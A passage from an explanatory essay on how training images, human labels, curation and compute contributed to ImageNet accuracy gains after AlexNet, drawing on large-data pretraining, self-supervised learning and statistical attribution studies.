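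The factor of 44 is uncertain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. Smoothing the training schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured savings by a factor of two to four. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the measured pace of improvement could also be about ten times faster or slower depending on whether the target is hard or easy. The factor may also be too low because nobody had tuned the later designs to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly.

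Dividing the 17 years on 2002 processors by 44 gives about five months. That is optimistic, because newer designs tend to use chips less efficiently, but even a factor of 30 changes what older hardware could have done. A team with ImageNet and the methods of 2019 might have matched AlexNet on ordinary computers from 2002. The compute AlexNet needed depended on the methods of 2012 as much as on the task.

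In the formula from earlier, the data term $B/D^{b}$ depends only on the number of images and the method. The winners of 2017 had an error of 2.25% with the same images as in 2012, so their data term can't have been larger than that. At least 14 of the 16.4 points of error in 2012 were therefore removable without labeling more photographs. In that sense, 1.2 million images didn't cap accuracy for at least five years.

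The number of labels in ImageNet may still have limited AlexNet's accuracy. A better method can lower $B$ by learning more from each label, so the data term could have been large for the older method. Two results suggest that it was. Going from 62 to 90 passes raised AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so longer training had almost stopped helping, and Zeiler and Fergus found that a similar network overfitted when they made its last layers bigger. With the methods of 2012, more images might have helped more than another year of faster chips.

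None of this shows that fewer images would have been enough. EfficientNet-b0 was still trained on all 1.28 million labeled images. Hernandez and Brown use "data efficiency" to describe the reduction in passes over those images, in this case from 90 to 4. Researchers had also spent those years choosing designs that worked well on a dataset of this size, and the same designs might have lost their advantage on a smaller one.

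Experiments with subsets of ImageNet are more informative. Hestness and colleagues found that each halving of the number of images raised the top-5 error of ResNets by about 40%. Starting from ResNet-50's error of 7.2%, three halvings would give about 20%, close to AlexNet's 21% in the same comparison. So a ResNet could perhaps have matched AlexNet with an eighth of the labels, or about 160 images per class. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a fitted curve, and ResNets did not yet exist in 2012.

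## What training sets far larger than ImageNet added

In 2017, most leading networks still trained on the same 1.2 million photographs as AlexNet, although chips had become much faster and networks much deeper. With more compute, images may have become the binding constraint again. Google and Facebook could test this because they had hundreds of millions of photographs that already came with some kind of label.

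### 300 million images with noisy labels

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images. An algorithm chose the labels from 18,291 categories, using signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback. About 20% of the labels are wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses are labeled "tortoise". The categories are also very uneven, with more than two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

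"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) describes a 101-layer ResNet trained first on JFT-300M, which has more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet, and then on ImageNet itself. It reached 79.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone, so the extra images removed 1.7 points of error. Better training settings had removed another 1.1 points, since an earlier public version of the network, also trained only on ImageNet, scored 76.4%. About 11% of the ImageNet test images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but leaving them out made almost no difference to the results.

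Object detection gained more. Average precision rose from 76.3% to 81.4% on PASCAL VOC and from 34.3% to 36.7% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a stricter scoring rule.

To get a learning curve, Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images $D$:

$$\text{score} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} D$$

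On COCO, 30 million images gave 31.9% and 300 million gave 36.8%, so $\beta$ is about 4.9 points per tenfold increase, or 1.5 per doubling. A constant gain per tenfold increase is consistent with the power law in the earlier formula, because when the exponent $b$ is small, $B/D^{b}$ looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale over a limited range.

Deeper networks benefited more from the extra images. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the COCO score by 1.9 points for a 50-layer ResNet and by 3 points for a 152-layer one.

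### The large run was short of compute

The 300-million-image run took two months on 50 graphics chips, or about 3,000 chip-days, compared with 11 for AlexNet. Sun and colleagues ran out of time after four passes over the data, though the full schedule called for about ten. The table shows how the COCO score changed with the number of passes.

| Pretraining data | Passes | COCO average precision |
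|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3 | 22.2% |
| ImageNet | 12 | 27.4% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 34.5% |
| JFT-300M | 1.3 | 35.0% |
| JFT-300M | 2.6 | 36.1% |
| JFT-300M | 4 | 36.8% |

The score was still rising when training stopped. Going from 2.6 passes over the data to 4 added 0.7 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling of training time. That is close to the 1.5 points gained per doubling of the dataset.

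Compute also contributed to those 1.5 points, because Sun and colleagues measured every subset after its fourth pass, so a network with a tenth of the images also got a tenth of the compute. The table allows a rough correction. Four passes over 100 million images take about as much computation as 1.3 passes over 300 million. If the 100-million subset lay on the logarithmic line, it scored about 34.5%, while the full dataset scored 35.0% for the same computation. Tripling the number of images at constant compute would then have added only half a point, and the other 1.8 points would have come from training three times as long. This estimate depends on single runs and one interpolated score, but it suggests that much of the apparent logarithmic return to data came from added compute.

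On the other hand, the training settings came from experience with datasets of about a million images, and a thorough search for better ones would have taken too much compute. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, therefore treat the published gains from much larger datasets as lower bounds. Several of them worked at Scale AI, which sells data labeling.

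### Why an earlier curve had flattened

Two years before the JFT-300M results, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues at Facebook (2015) found much less benefit from a large dataset. In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, they trained networks on 99 million Flickr photographs to predict words in their titles, captions and hashtags. AlexNet's predictions kept improving well beyond a million photographs but leveled off at around 50 million.

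The features a network learned from the larger training set were about as useful for most other tasks as those it learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled images. On PASCAL VOC 2007, they gave 62.4% average precision, compared with 59.8% for the ImageNet features. But they were less accurate at classifying flower species, at 69.7% compared with 80.3%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the plateau occurred because the Flickr photographs all came from one website and had noisier labels than JFT-300M, and because the networks were smaller. They think network size mattered more.

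Joulin and colleagues also suspected that their networks were too small. GoogLeNet beat AlexNet by 16 points on ImageNet classification when both used features learned from ImageNet, but trailed it by one point when both used features learned from Flickr. GoogLeNet is narrower and has fewer weights, so it may have lacked the capacity for the variety of the Flickr data.

A later Facebook study suggests that noise matters less. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained networks to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs. In one experiment with a billion photographs, replacing 10% of the hashtags with random ones lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. The network was large, and noise might lower a small one's accuracy more.

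The number of weights is a poor measure of network size here. The smallest Instagram network had 43 million weights, fewer than AlexNet's 60 million, but it did about 11 times as much arithmetic per image. Its accuracy kept rising well beyond 50 million photographs. AlexNet probably lacked depth and computation per image, so the Flickr plateau was at least partly due to limited compute.

### Billions of Instagram photographs

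Mahajan and colleagues trained on up to 3.5 billion photographs, using their hashtags as labels. Nobody checked the hashtags, and the only cleaning was to merge synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos using WordNet. Two passes over the full set took 22 days on 336 GPUs.

Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, and it rose faster for larger networks. The gains got smaller between 1 billion and 3.5 billion photographs, even on tests where accuracy was far below its maximum. Training schedules were again longer for larger datasets, so these curves mix the effects of data and compute.

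Comparing network sizes better separates the effects of data and compute. One large network reached 79.6% top-1 accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone and 84.2% after pretraining on 940 million Instagram photographs. A version with 4.3 times as much arithmetic per image did no better on ImageNet alone, but reached 85.4% with the Instagram photographs. The extra compute helped only with the extra images, so the two inputs were complements. By 2018, images had become the binding constraint for this family of networks when trained on ImageNet alone, while network size was the limit when close to a billion photographs were available.

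Better designs could still raise accuracy without more training images, as the ImageNet contest had shown. The previous record, 82.7%, came from an optimized network design without additional photographs. It was 3.1 points above the 79.6% network, about two-thirds of the 4.6-point gain from the Instagram photographs.

The choice of labels also mattered. Mahajan and colleagues compared 940 million photographs whose hashtags matched ImageNet's classes with 3.5 billion that had a much wider range of hashtags. When they froze the features and trained only a final classifier, the smaller set gave 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet and the larger one 83.6%. Matching the hashtags to the test helped almost as much as using nearly four times as many photographs. But on a harder test with 9,000 classes, the same kind of network scored about 7 points higher when trained on the wider range of hashtags.

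### When more images help

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how data and compute interact. They used JFT-3B, a later version of Google's collection with nearly three billion images, and separately varied the number of images, the length of training and the size of the network. The networks were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them.

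The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for a simple classifier trained on the pretrained network's features, using ten labeled images per class. "Images processed" includes repeats. The large network does about 50 times as much arithmetic per image as the small one.

| Network | Images processed | 30 million different images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82 million | 23.5% | 23.7% | 23.5% | 23.6% |
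| Small | 16 billion | 51.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| Large | 82 million | 49.6% | 49.7% | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| Large | 1.6 billion | 72.2% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Large | 16 billion | 67.2% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

A hundred times as many images made almost no difference to the small network, however long it trained. The extra images didn't help the large network either when training was short, but they added 14.3 points after the longest training.

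In the short runs, most of a three-billion-image dataset goes unseen, because a run that processes 82 million images can't use more than 82 million different ones. Repeating images also does little harm at first. In the 1.6-billion-image runs, the large network trained on each image in the 300-million set five or six times and did as well as with fresh images. With the 30-million set, it trained on each image about 55 times, and accuracy was almost five points lower. In the longest run, it trained on each of those 30 million images about 550 times and did worse than after the shorter run, a clear case of overfitting.

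These results don't fit the simple formula, which just adds the compute and data terms. More images helped only once the network was large enough and had trained long enough to learn what it could from the images it already had.

The largest model had nearly two billion weights and reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy after further training on ImageNet. Zhai and colleagues found that the largest networks still improved when the training set grew from one to three billion images. JFT-3B also improved on JFT-300M in ways other than size. Networks trained on it were about one point more accurate, and they were already ahead before they had processed 300 million images, too few to exhaust either dataset.

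### One hundred billion image-text pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 100 billion web images, each paired with text from the page where it appeared. This was ten times the size of the largest dataset previously reported. The models learn to match each image to its text, and can then classify a photograph without any labeled examples by choosing the class name that fits it best.

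The Google DeepMind team trained models on the full set of 100 billion pairs and on random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. To keep compute the same, every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, which took 100 passes over the 1 billion subset, ten over the 10 billion subset and one over the full set. The table gives error rates for their largest model.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
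|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption of a COCO photograph | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Naming the country of a household photograph | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Finding a photograph from a description in Telugu | 98.2% | 84.4% | 79.6% |

Increasing the training set from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs hardly changed results on ImageNet and COCO, and the difference across all the standard tests of this kind wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy at recognizing where a photograph was taken improved by more than five points, and results improved more for less common languages than for common ones.

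Telugu makes up about 0.036% of the data. The smallest set has roughly 360,000 pairs in Telugu, fewer than ImageNet has images, and the largest has 36 million. A dataset can be far larger than a model needs to recognize dogs and cars and still have few examples of a rare language or an unfamiliar kind of house. Even the largest set, with 100 billion pairs, has only about a million in Maori, and the error rate for Maori stayed at around 99%.

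New images may still help with common objects, despite the flat ImageNet result. Training stopped after 100 billion pairs, which was only ten passes through the middle dataset, and the JFT-3B results suggest that a handful of repeats does little harm. Longer training might widen the gap between the middle and largest datasets. Wang and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the error with unlimited training, and for ImageNet they got 24.5% with 10 billion pairs and 23.3% with 100 billion. This would still be a small gain, and across the standard tests such differences weren't significant either.

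Their largest model had only about 600 million weights for processing images, a third as many as the largest JFT-3B model. They argue that model size wasn't the limit, because a model that was too small should have done worst on rare concepts, and those were where results improved. That is reasonable evidence, but a larger model might still have improved on ImageNet as well.

Whether a dataset is large enough or good enough depends on the test. Models trained on the five billion English image-text pairs whose text best matched the image did better on the standard tests than models trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size, but worse on tests of cultural diversity.

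### From thousands of images to a million

Extending these curves backwards would give a poor estimate of what ImageNet added in 2012. In Yosinski's experiment, doubling the ImageNet images per class from 500 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of AlexNet's design by 6.5 points. The 940 million Instagram photographs amount to more than nine further doublings and added 4.6 points, or about half a point per doubling. The networks and labels differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the gains from late doublings are little help in estimating the gains from early ones.

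Learning curves also change shape. Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj (2024), in *How much data do you need?*, describe three stages: a model first does little better than guessing, then improves along a power law, and finally levels off. For ResNets on ImageNet, the first stage ended at about 25 images per class, which is within the range of the photo collections of the 2000s. The large-data curves start with millions of images, well past that stage.

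In most of these studies, the networks were also trained on a second labeled dataset before testing. The JFT-300M network was trained on all of ImageNet before it reached 79.2% accuracy, so the result measures what 300 million images add to a million labeled ones. The second dataset also complicates detection results. Emam and colleagues cite evidence that a detector trained on COCO from random weights can match one pretrained on ImageNet if it trains for long enough and has more than about a tenth of COCO's images.

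None of the large-data studies trained a hand-designed encoding on the same images, so they don't show whether the Fisher vector would have fallen further behind with 300 million images or kept pace. The largest learning curve for that comparison is still from the 2011 Flickr experiment, which ended at 926,000 photographs.

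## Whether the scarce input was labels or images

ImageNet provided photographs, labels naming the objects in them, and curation, meaning that people had chosen the contest's 1,000 categories, balanced them and removed pictures that didn't match their category. Unlabeled photographs were already plentiful by 2012. Labels were the scarce input only if networks couldn't learn enough from photographs without them.

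### Two early attempts to avoid hand labeling

In *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how large a collection would have to be for simple matching to recognize objects. They spent eight months collecting the 79 million TinyImages pictures, each labeled only with its search term. To name a new picture, their program found the 80 most similar ones and counted each one's noun as a vote. A vote for "chemist" also counted as a vote for "person", so many of the wrong labels canceled out.

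The method worked well for people, who appear in 23% of the pictures. It found them about as reliably as a dedicated face detector given full-size photographs. Accuracy fell as the categories became more specific, and the matches improved only when the collection grew many times larger.

Torralba and colleagues estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 44% of the labels, or some 35 million, were correct. Even the ImageNet team's lower estimate of 10 to 25% implies at least 8 million correct labels, six times as many as the 2012 contest supplied. But nobody knew which labels were correct. Researchers later relabeled 60,000 of the pictures by hand to make CIFAR-10.

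In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used no labels in the first stage of training. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to turn an image into a code and rebuild the image from it, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training the network's billion weights took three days on 16,000 processor cores.

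One unit in the network came to respond to faces, although the training frames had no labels showing which ones contained faces. Used as a face detector, it classified 81.7% of test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When the team removed the frames with faces and retrained the network, the best unit reached only 72.5%.

The features helped much less with naming objects. Le and colleagues then trained the whole network on labeled ImageNet photographs in about 22,000 categories, and it classified 15.8% of the images correctly, compared with 13.6% without the unlabeled stage. Three days on 16,000 cores is 48,000 core-days, about 30 times AlexNet's run if that run equals 1,500 core-days. Even with this much compute, the methods of the time couldn't replace labels with unlabeled images.

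### How a network learns without labels

The first method to come close to training with labels on ImageNet was contrastive learning. A well-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built from mostly familiar parts. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks 4,096 photographs and makes two altered copies of each, by cropping at random, distorting the colors and blurring.
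2. A ResNet turns each of the 8,192 copies into a list of numbers, and a small extra network shortens that list to 128 numbers, called $z$.
3. The program measures how similar every pair of lists is.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights so that two copies of the same photograph get more similar lists, and copies of different photographs get less similar ones.

For copies $i$ and $j$ of the same photograph, the error to reduce is

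$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, and $\tau$ is a constant such as 0.1. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for copy $i$ out of 8,191 candidates. If every candidate is equally similar, that probability is 1 in 8,191 and the error is 9.0. If the partner has a similarity of 1, every other candidate has a similarity of 0, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the probability is 73% and the error falls to 0.3.

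The alterations determine what the network has to learn. With crops alone, it could match copies by overall color, since two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors. Distorting the colors forces it to use shapes and textures instead. After this pretraining, researchers discard the small extra network, add a classifier and train on whatever labels they have.

### Accuracy with 1%, 10% and all of the labels

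Later in 2020, much the same team published an improved version of the method, SimCLRv2, in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). It uses larger networks and keeps part of the small extra network.

The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Every self-supervised network was first pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs without their labels, then trained on 12,811 labels (1%), 128,116 labels (10%) or all of them. The compute figures are rough estimates that count both copies of each photograph and assume arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of weights. For networks without pretraining, the figures are for training on all the labels.

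| Pretraining | Network | Compute (AlexNet = 1) | 1% of labels | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50 | 5 | 25.4% | 56.4% | 76.6% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 110 | 48.3% | 65.6% | 69.3% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50, four times as wide | 1,800 | 63.0% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| SimCLRv2 | ResNet-50 | 90 | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| SimCLRv2 | Largest ResNet-152 | 2,900 | 74.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
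| None | Largest ResNet-152 | 170 | – | – | 80.5% |

SimCLR's results with all labels are lower partly because only the final classifier learned from them.

Pretraining helps most when labels are few. SimCLRv2 more than doubles the ResNet-50's accuracy with 1% of the labels and adds nothing with all of them. This fits the argument Emam and colleagues made in 2021 that self-supervision hardly raises accuracy when labels are plentiful, but the largest network gained 2.6 points from pretraining even with every label.

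A larger network also needs fewer labels. A double-width ResNet-152, with about ten times the weights of a ResNet-50, reached 70.2% accuracy with 1% of the labels, while the ResNet-50 needed 10% of them to reach 68.4%. The choice of method seems to matter less. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (2025) lists six earlier methods that range from 42.6% to 49.8% with 1% of the labels.

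A network needs many images even when few of them have human labels, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. They used the predictions of a SimCLRv2 network that had learned from 1% of the labels to train a new ResNet-50. The new network reached 23.6% accuracy when trained on predictions for only the 12,811 labeled photographs, and 69.0% when trained on predictions for all 1.28 million. The human labels were the same in both cases, so the extra photographs account for the whole difference.

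Progress since then has come mostly from larger networks and more photographs. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 6.7 billion weights mainly on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. They used self-distillation, in which a "student" network receives small crops of an image and is trained to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives larger crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. A simple classifier trained on the finished features with all of ImageNet's labels reached 88.4% accuracy. The best networks pretrained on captions reached 89.3%, and the best one pretrained on billions of labeled images reached 89.5% in a slightly different test. By 2025, leaving out labels during pretraining lowered accuracy by about one point.

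Researchers still use the older tests with few labels. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) reports new best results for a ResNet-50 with 1% and 10% of ImageNet's labels. On the much easier CIFAR-10, *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) shows frozen SimCLR features reaching 90.1% accuracy with about 2,000 labels, which is higher than the linear classifier on random features in Recht's comparison reached with all 50,000. Adding the other 48,000 labels hardly improves the SimCLR result.

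### How much compute replaces a million labels

A single AlexNet reached 81.8% top-5 accuracy with 1.28 million labels. A ResNet-50 without pretraining later reached 80.4% with a tenth of them, so better network design alone made most of those labels unnecessary. This supports the earlier estimate that a ResNet could match AlexNet with about an eighth of the labels.

Going down to 1% took self-supervision. A SimCLR network of double width reached 83.0% top-5 accuracy with 12,811 labels. It does about 20 times AlexNet's arithmetic per image, on two copies of each photograph, for 1,000 passes instead of 90:

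$$20 \times 2 \times \frac{1000}{90} \approx 440$$

At AlexNet's level of accuracy, then, about 440 times the compute and a better design replaced nearly 1.27 million labels, with no extra photographs.

Replacing labels takes more compute at the accuracy of a modern network. A ResNet-50 trained on all the labels gets 76.6% top-1 accuracy. One SimCLRv2 network got 77.0% with a tenth of the labels, using roughly 100 times the compute. The largest one matched 76.6% with 1% of the labels after a further round of training on its own predictions, using roughly 800 times the compute. Removing the first 1.15 million labels therefore multiplied the compute by about 100, and removing the next 115,000 multiplied it by about another 8, so each label took more compute to replace as fewer remained.

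Google could have afforded that much compute in 2012, and perhaps a university lab could have too. A run with 440 times AlexNet's computation would have taken more than six years on Krizhevsky's two graphics cards but about six weeks on Le's 16,000 cores, assuming they could run a ResNet as efficiently as AlexNet. Fourteen cards at about $500 each would have done the arithmetic in a year for about $7,000, compared with roughly $53,000 for labeling the contest images.

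That price covers only one run of a method that already works. At Krizhevsky's rate of dozens of runs, the cards would have cost several hundred thousand dollars, more than the labels. Their 3 gigabytes of memory would also have been a serious obstacle. Nobody had the method in 2012, since ResNets appeared in 2015 and contrastive learning took five more years to give these results. For a single run at AlexNet's accuracy, the lack of a known method was probably a greater constraint than hardware.

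No one in 2012 could have matched the accuracy of 2025. DINOv3's main training run processed 3.7 million image patches in each of a million steps. At six FLOP per weight for each patch, the run used about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly 300,000 times AlexNet's total. Le's cluster would have needed over 70 years to do the same computation. The final model took 61,440 hours of chip time, and the whole project took about 9 million hours.

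### Human choices in unlabeled data

The exchange rates above cover only labels. SimCLR learned from ImageNet photographs that Mechanical Turk workers had already selected. Even without the labels, almost every photograph shows a clear example of one of 1,000 categories, and each category appears about equally often.

In *Position*, Lao (2026) argues that researchers should count choosing pictures centered on one object as human supervision. Contrastive learning assumes that two crops of a photograph show the same thing, which is usually true when a single object fills the frame. In a street scene, one crop may show a bus and the other a tree. Lao points out that DINO-family models improve with more pictures centered on one object, but get worse when the added pictures are more general.

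DINOv3 directly tests what selecting images adds. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion public Instagram images and trained the same kind of model for the same number of steps on the raw pool and on a curated mixture.

| Training images | ImageNet | Plant and animal species | Finding Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8% | 70.1% | 63.3% |
| Curated mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% | 85.9% |

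Curation added 2.4 points on ImageNet but around 20 on the other two tests. Everyday photographs contain plenty of dogs and cars, but a person or program may have to search for images of a rare beetle.

The curated mixture also drew on older human work. An earlier model, DINOv2, sorted the images into groups, and the team searched the pool for pictures similar to those in existing datasets. A tenth of DINOv3's pretraining batches consisted of ImageNet photographs without their labels. Over a million steps of 4,096 images, that is about 320 passes over ImageNet, compared with AlexNet's 90. DINOv3 therefore made heavy use of the work people had done in selecting images for ImageNet.

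However, the raw pool's 84.8% is higher than the accuracy of any ResNet in the earlier table, all of which used all the labels. Those steps would have processed about 800 million images at the usual batch size. That is a loose upper limit on how many unselected images are needed to replace ImageNet's 1.28 million selected ones in pretraining, given a much larger and newer network. The final classifier still used every ImageNet label.

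Even raw Instagram pictures reflect what photographers chose to photograph. The DINOv3 team also trained a model on 493 million randomly sampled satellite images, which involve no such choice, with almost unchanged settings. In one test of estimating forest height, this model's average error was 17% lower than that of an earlier self-supervised model. Self-supervision can therefore work on images that no photographer framed, though this was a different task from naming objects.

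Labels can also influence methods that train on unlabeled images, through tuning. SimCLR's designers chose its image alterations and other settings by how well the resulting features classified labeled ImageNet pictures. Strengthening the color distortion from an eighth of the final setting to the full setting raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%.

This leak is real but small in bits. Picking the best of 1,000 possible settings takes about 10 bits, as much as one ImageNet label carries. A few thousand labeled test pictures are enough to detect a difference of several points, and PASCAL VOC could have supplied those in 2012. People have a stronger influence through the ideas behind the settings. For example, someone has to know that mirroring a picture of a cat still leaves a cat, but that mirroring a road sign may change its meaning.

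### Captions as labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match web pictures with their text, like the models trained on 100 billion image-text pairs. Its training resembles SimCLR's, but it pairs each picture with its caption instead of another copy of the picture. In the comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, a CLIP model scored 76.6% on ImageNet without training on any ImageNet labels, the same as a ResNet-50 trained on all of them. A newer model of the same size scored 83.5%.

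Siméoni's team calls CLIP's training on captions weak supervision. The term is fair because a person wrote each caption, and a caption such as "my whippet at the beach" names the object. CLIP still relies on labels, so it isn't evidence that a network can do without them. People wrote those labels for their own reasons, so nobody has to pay for labeling.

DINOv3 shows that a network can learn most of what it needs to recognize objects from pictures, and learn the objects' names from text later. Its developers took a smaller version that had learned from pictures without text and then trained it to match pictures with captions. It scored 82.3% on ImageNet, about a point below the best caption-trained model of its size.

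Captions, like photographs, were already plentiful in 2012. Joulin's Flickr experiment is the closest test of whether they could have replaced ImageNet at the time. It trained a network of AlexNet's design on 99 million captioned photographs, and the resulting features were about as useful for most other tasks as those learned from ImageNet. By that measure, it took up to 80 captioned photographs to replace one checked label.

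## Statistical estimates of the share of progress due to data

The experiments described so far change one input and measure the effect on accuracy. Statistical studies instead collect published results from many networks, which differ in date, compute and training data, and fit one formula to all of them. The main such study for ImageNet attributes a small share of the progress since 2012 to data. But its formula implies that AlexNet would have lost very little accuracy with a tenth of the images, and experiments contradict that.

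### Fitting a formula to published networks

Thompson and colleagues collected ImageNet results from published papers and related each network's error to its compute. Compute alone explained 43% of the variance in performance, and a time trend representing better methods explained another 12%. Their formula had no term for the amount of training data, so they couldn't use it to estimate data's share of the progress.

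Erdil and Besiroglu added one. They extended a collection of 124 networks from the same project and modeled top-1 accuracy $P$ as the product of two S-shaped curves:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(Y - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln\frac{c}{4.7 \times 10^{17}}$$

$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln\frac{n}{1.28 \times 10^{6}}$$

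Here $Y$ is the year, $c$ is training compute in FLOP and $n$ is the number of training images. $C$ and $D$ now stand for "effective" compute and data, which also account for how well the methods of the time used each input. The divisors are AlexNet's values, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

Each curve lies between 0 and 1 and limits accuracy, so a network's accuracy can't exceed $\sigma(D)$ however much compute it has. When both curves are close to 1, the error is roughly the sum of a compute term and a data term, as in the earlier formula, with exponents $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ and $\beta_{\text{data}}$.

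| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | AlexNet's effective compute | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ | Yearly gain from using compute better | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| $\beta_1$ | AlexNet's effective data | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| $\beta_{\text{year}}$ | Yearly gain from using images better | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
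| $\beta_{\text{data}}$ | Effect of more images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The intervals come from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the networks. Most papers didn't report total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's design and the length of training, or from the hardware and running time.

### The shares

They used the Shapley rule described earlier to divide up the gain from one network to another. The table shows some of their comparisons. ResNeXt-101 is a later relative of ResNet. BiT-L and ViT-e are large Google networks pretrained on versions of the JFT collection.

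| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* sums up the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

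A rule that credits only inputs that change assigns data no share of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, because both networks trained on the same ImageNet images. The share would be zero even if both networks would have been useless without those images.

BiT-L beat AlexNet by 24.2 points, and data accounted for 12.1% of that gain, or 2.9 points. ViT-e beat ResNeXt-101 by 10.0 points, and data accounted for 28.1%, or 2.8 points. Data contributed about as many points in the second comparison as in the first, but its share was larger because the total gain was smaller. The larger shares in the later comparisons therefore don't mean that data had become more productive.

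By the same formula, algorithmic improvements that save compute account for 59.7% of the total gain between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and those that save data account for 5.2%. On this estimate, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, compared with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured.

The saving in data is much less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods were worth about 38% more images each year, but the interval runs from −47% to 134%, which includes both no saving and a large one. Experiments point to a large saving, since a ResNet-50 trained with a tenth of ImageNet's labels came within 1.4 points of AlexNet's top-5 accuracy. Such a saving can't be measured directly from a sample of networks that all had the full dataset.

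### What the formula predicts for AlexNet with fewer images

For AlexNet itself, the year terms and logarithms are zero, which leaves

$$P = \sigma(0.889) \times \sigma(1.783) = 0.709 \times 0.856 = 0.607$$

or 60.7%. A tenth of the compute lowers $C$ by $0.154 \times \ln 10 = 0.355$, and the predicted accuracy falls to 54.0%. A tenth of the images lowers $D$ by only 0.145, and the prediction is 59.3%. In the other direction, doubling the compute adds 1.8 points and doubling the images adds 0.4. By this formula, compute was clearly the binding constraint in 2012.

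A tenth of ImageNet is about 128 images per class. When Yosinski and colleagues trained AlexNet's design on 250 images per class, almost twice as many, it reached only 38.4%. Their runs with 100 or fewer failed to converge, but *Learning to Recognize Objects by Retaining other Factors of Variation* (2016) reports that AlexNet reached 28.8% top-5 accuracy with 40 images per class on the 2010 contest data. Top-1 accuracy can't be higher than that. The true figure for a tenth of the images is therefore probably around 30%, and the formula's 59.3% is at least 20 points too high.

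The next table compares drops in top-1 accuracy because the networks start from different accuracies. The second row comes from *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016), which trained a version of AlexNet on smaller images. The third row uses the previous section's results for a ResNet-50 without pretraining.

| Network | Images kept | Measured loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
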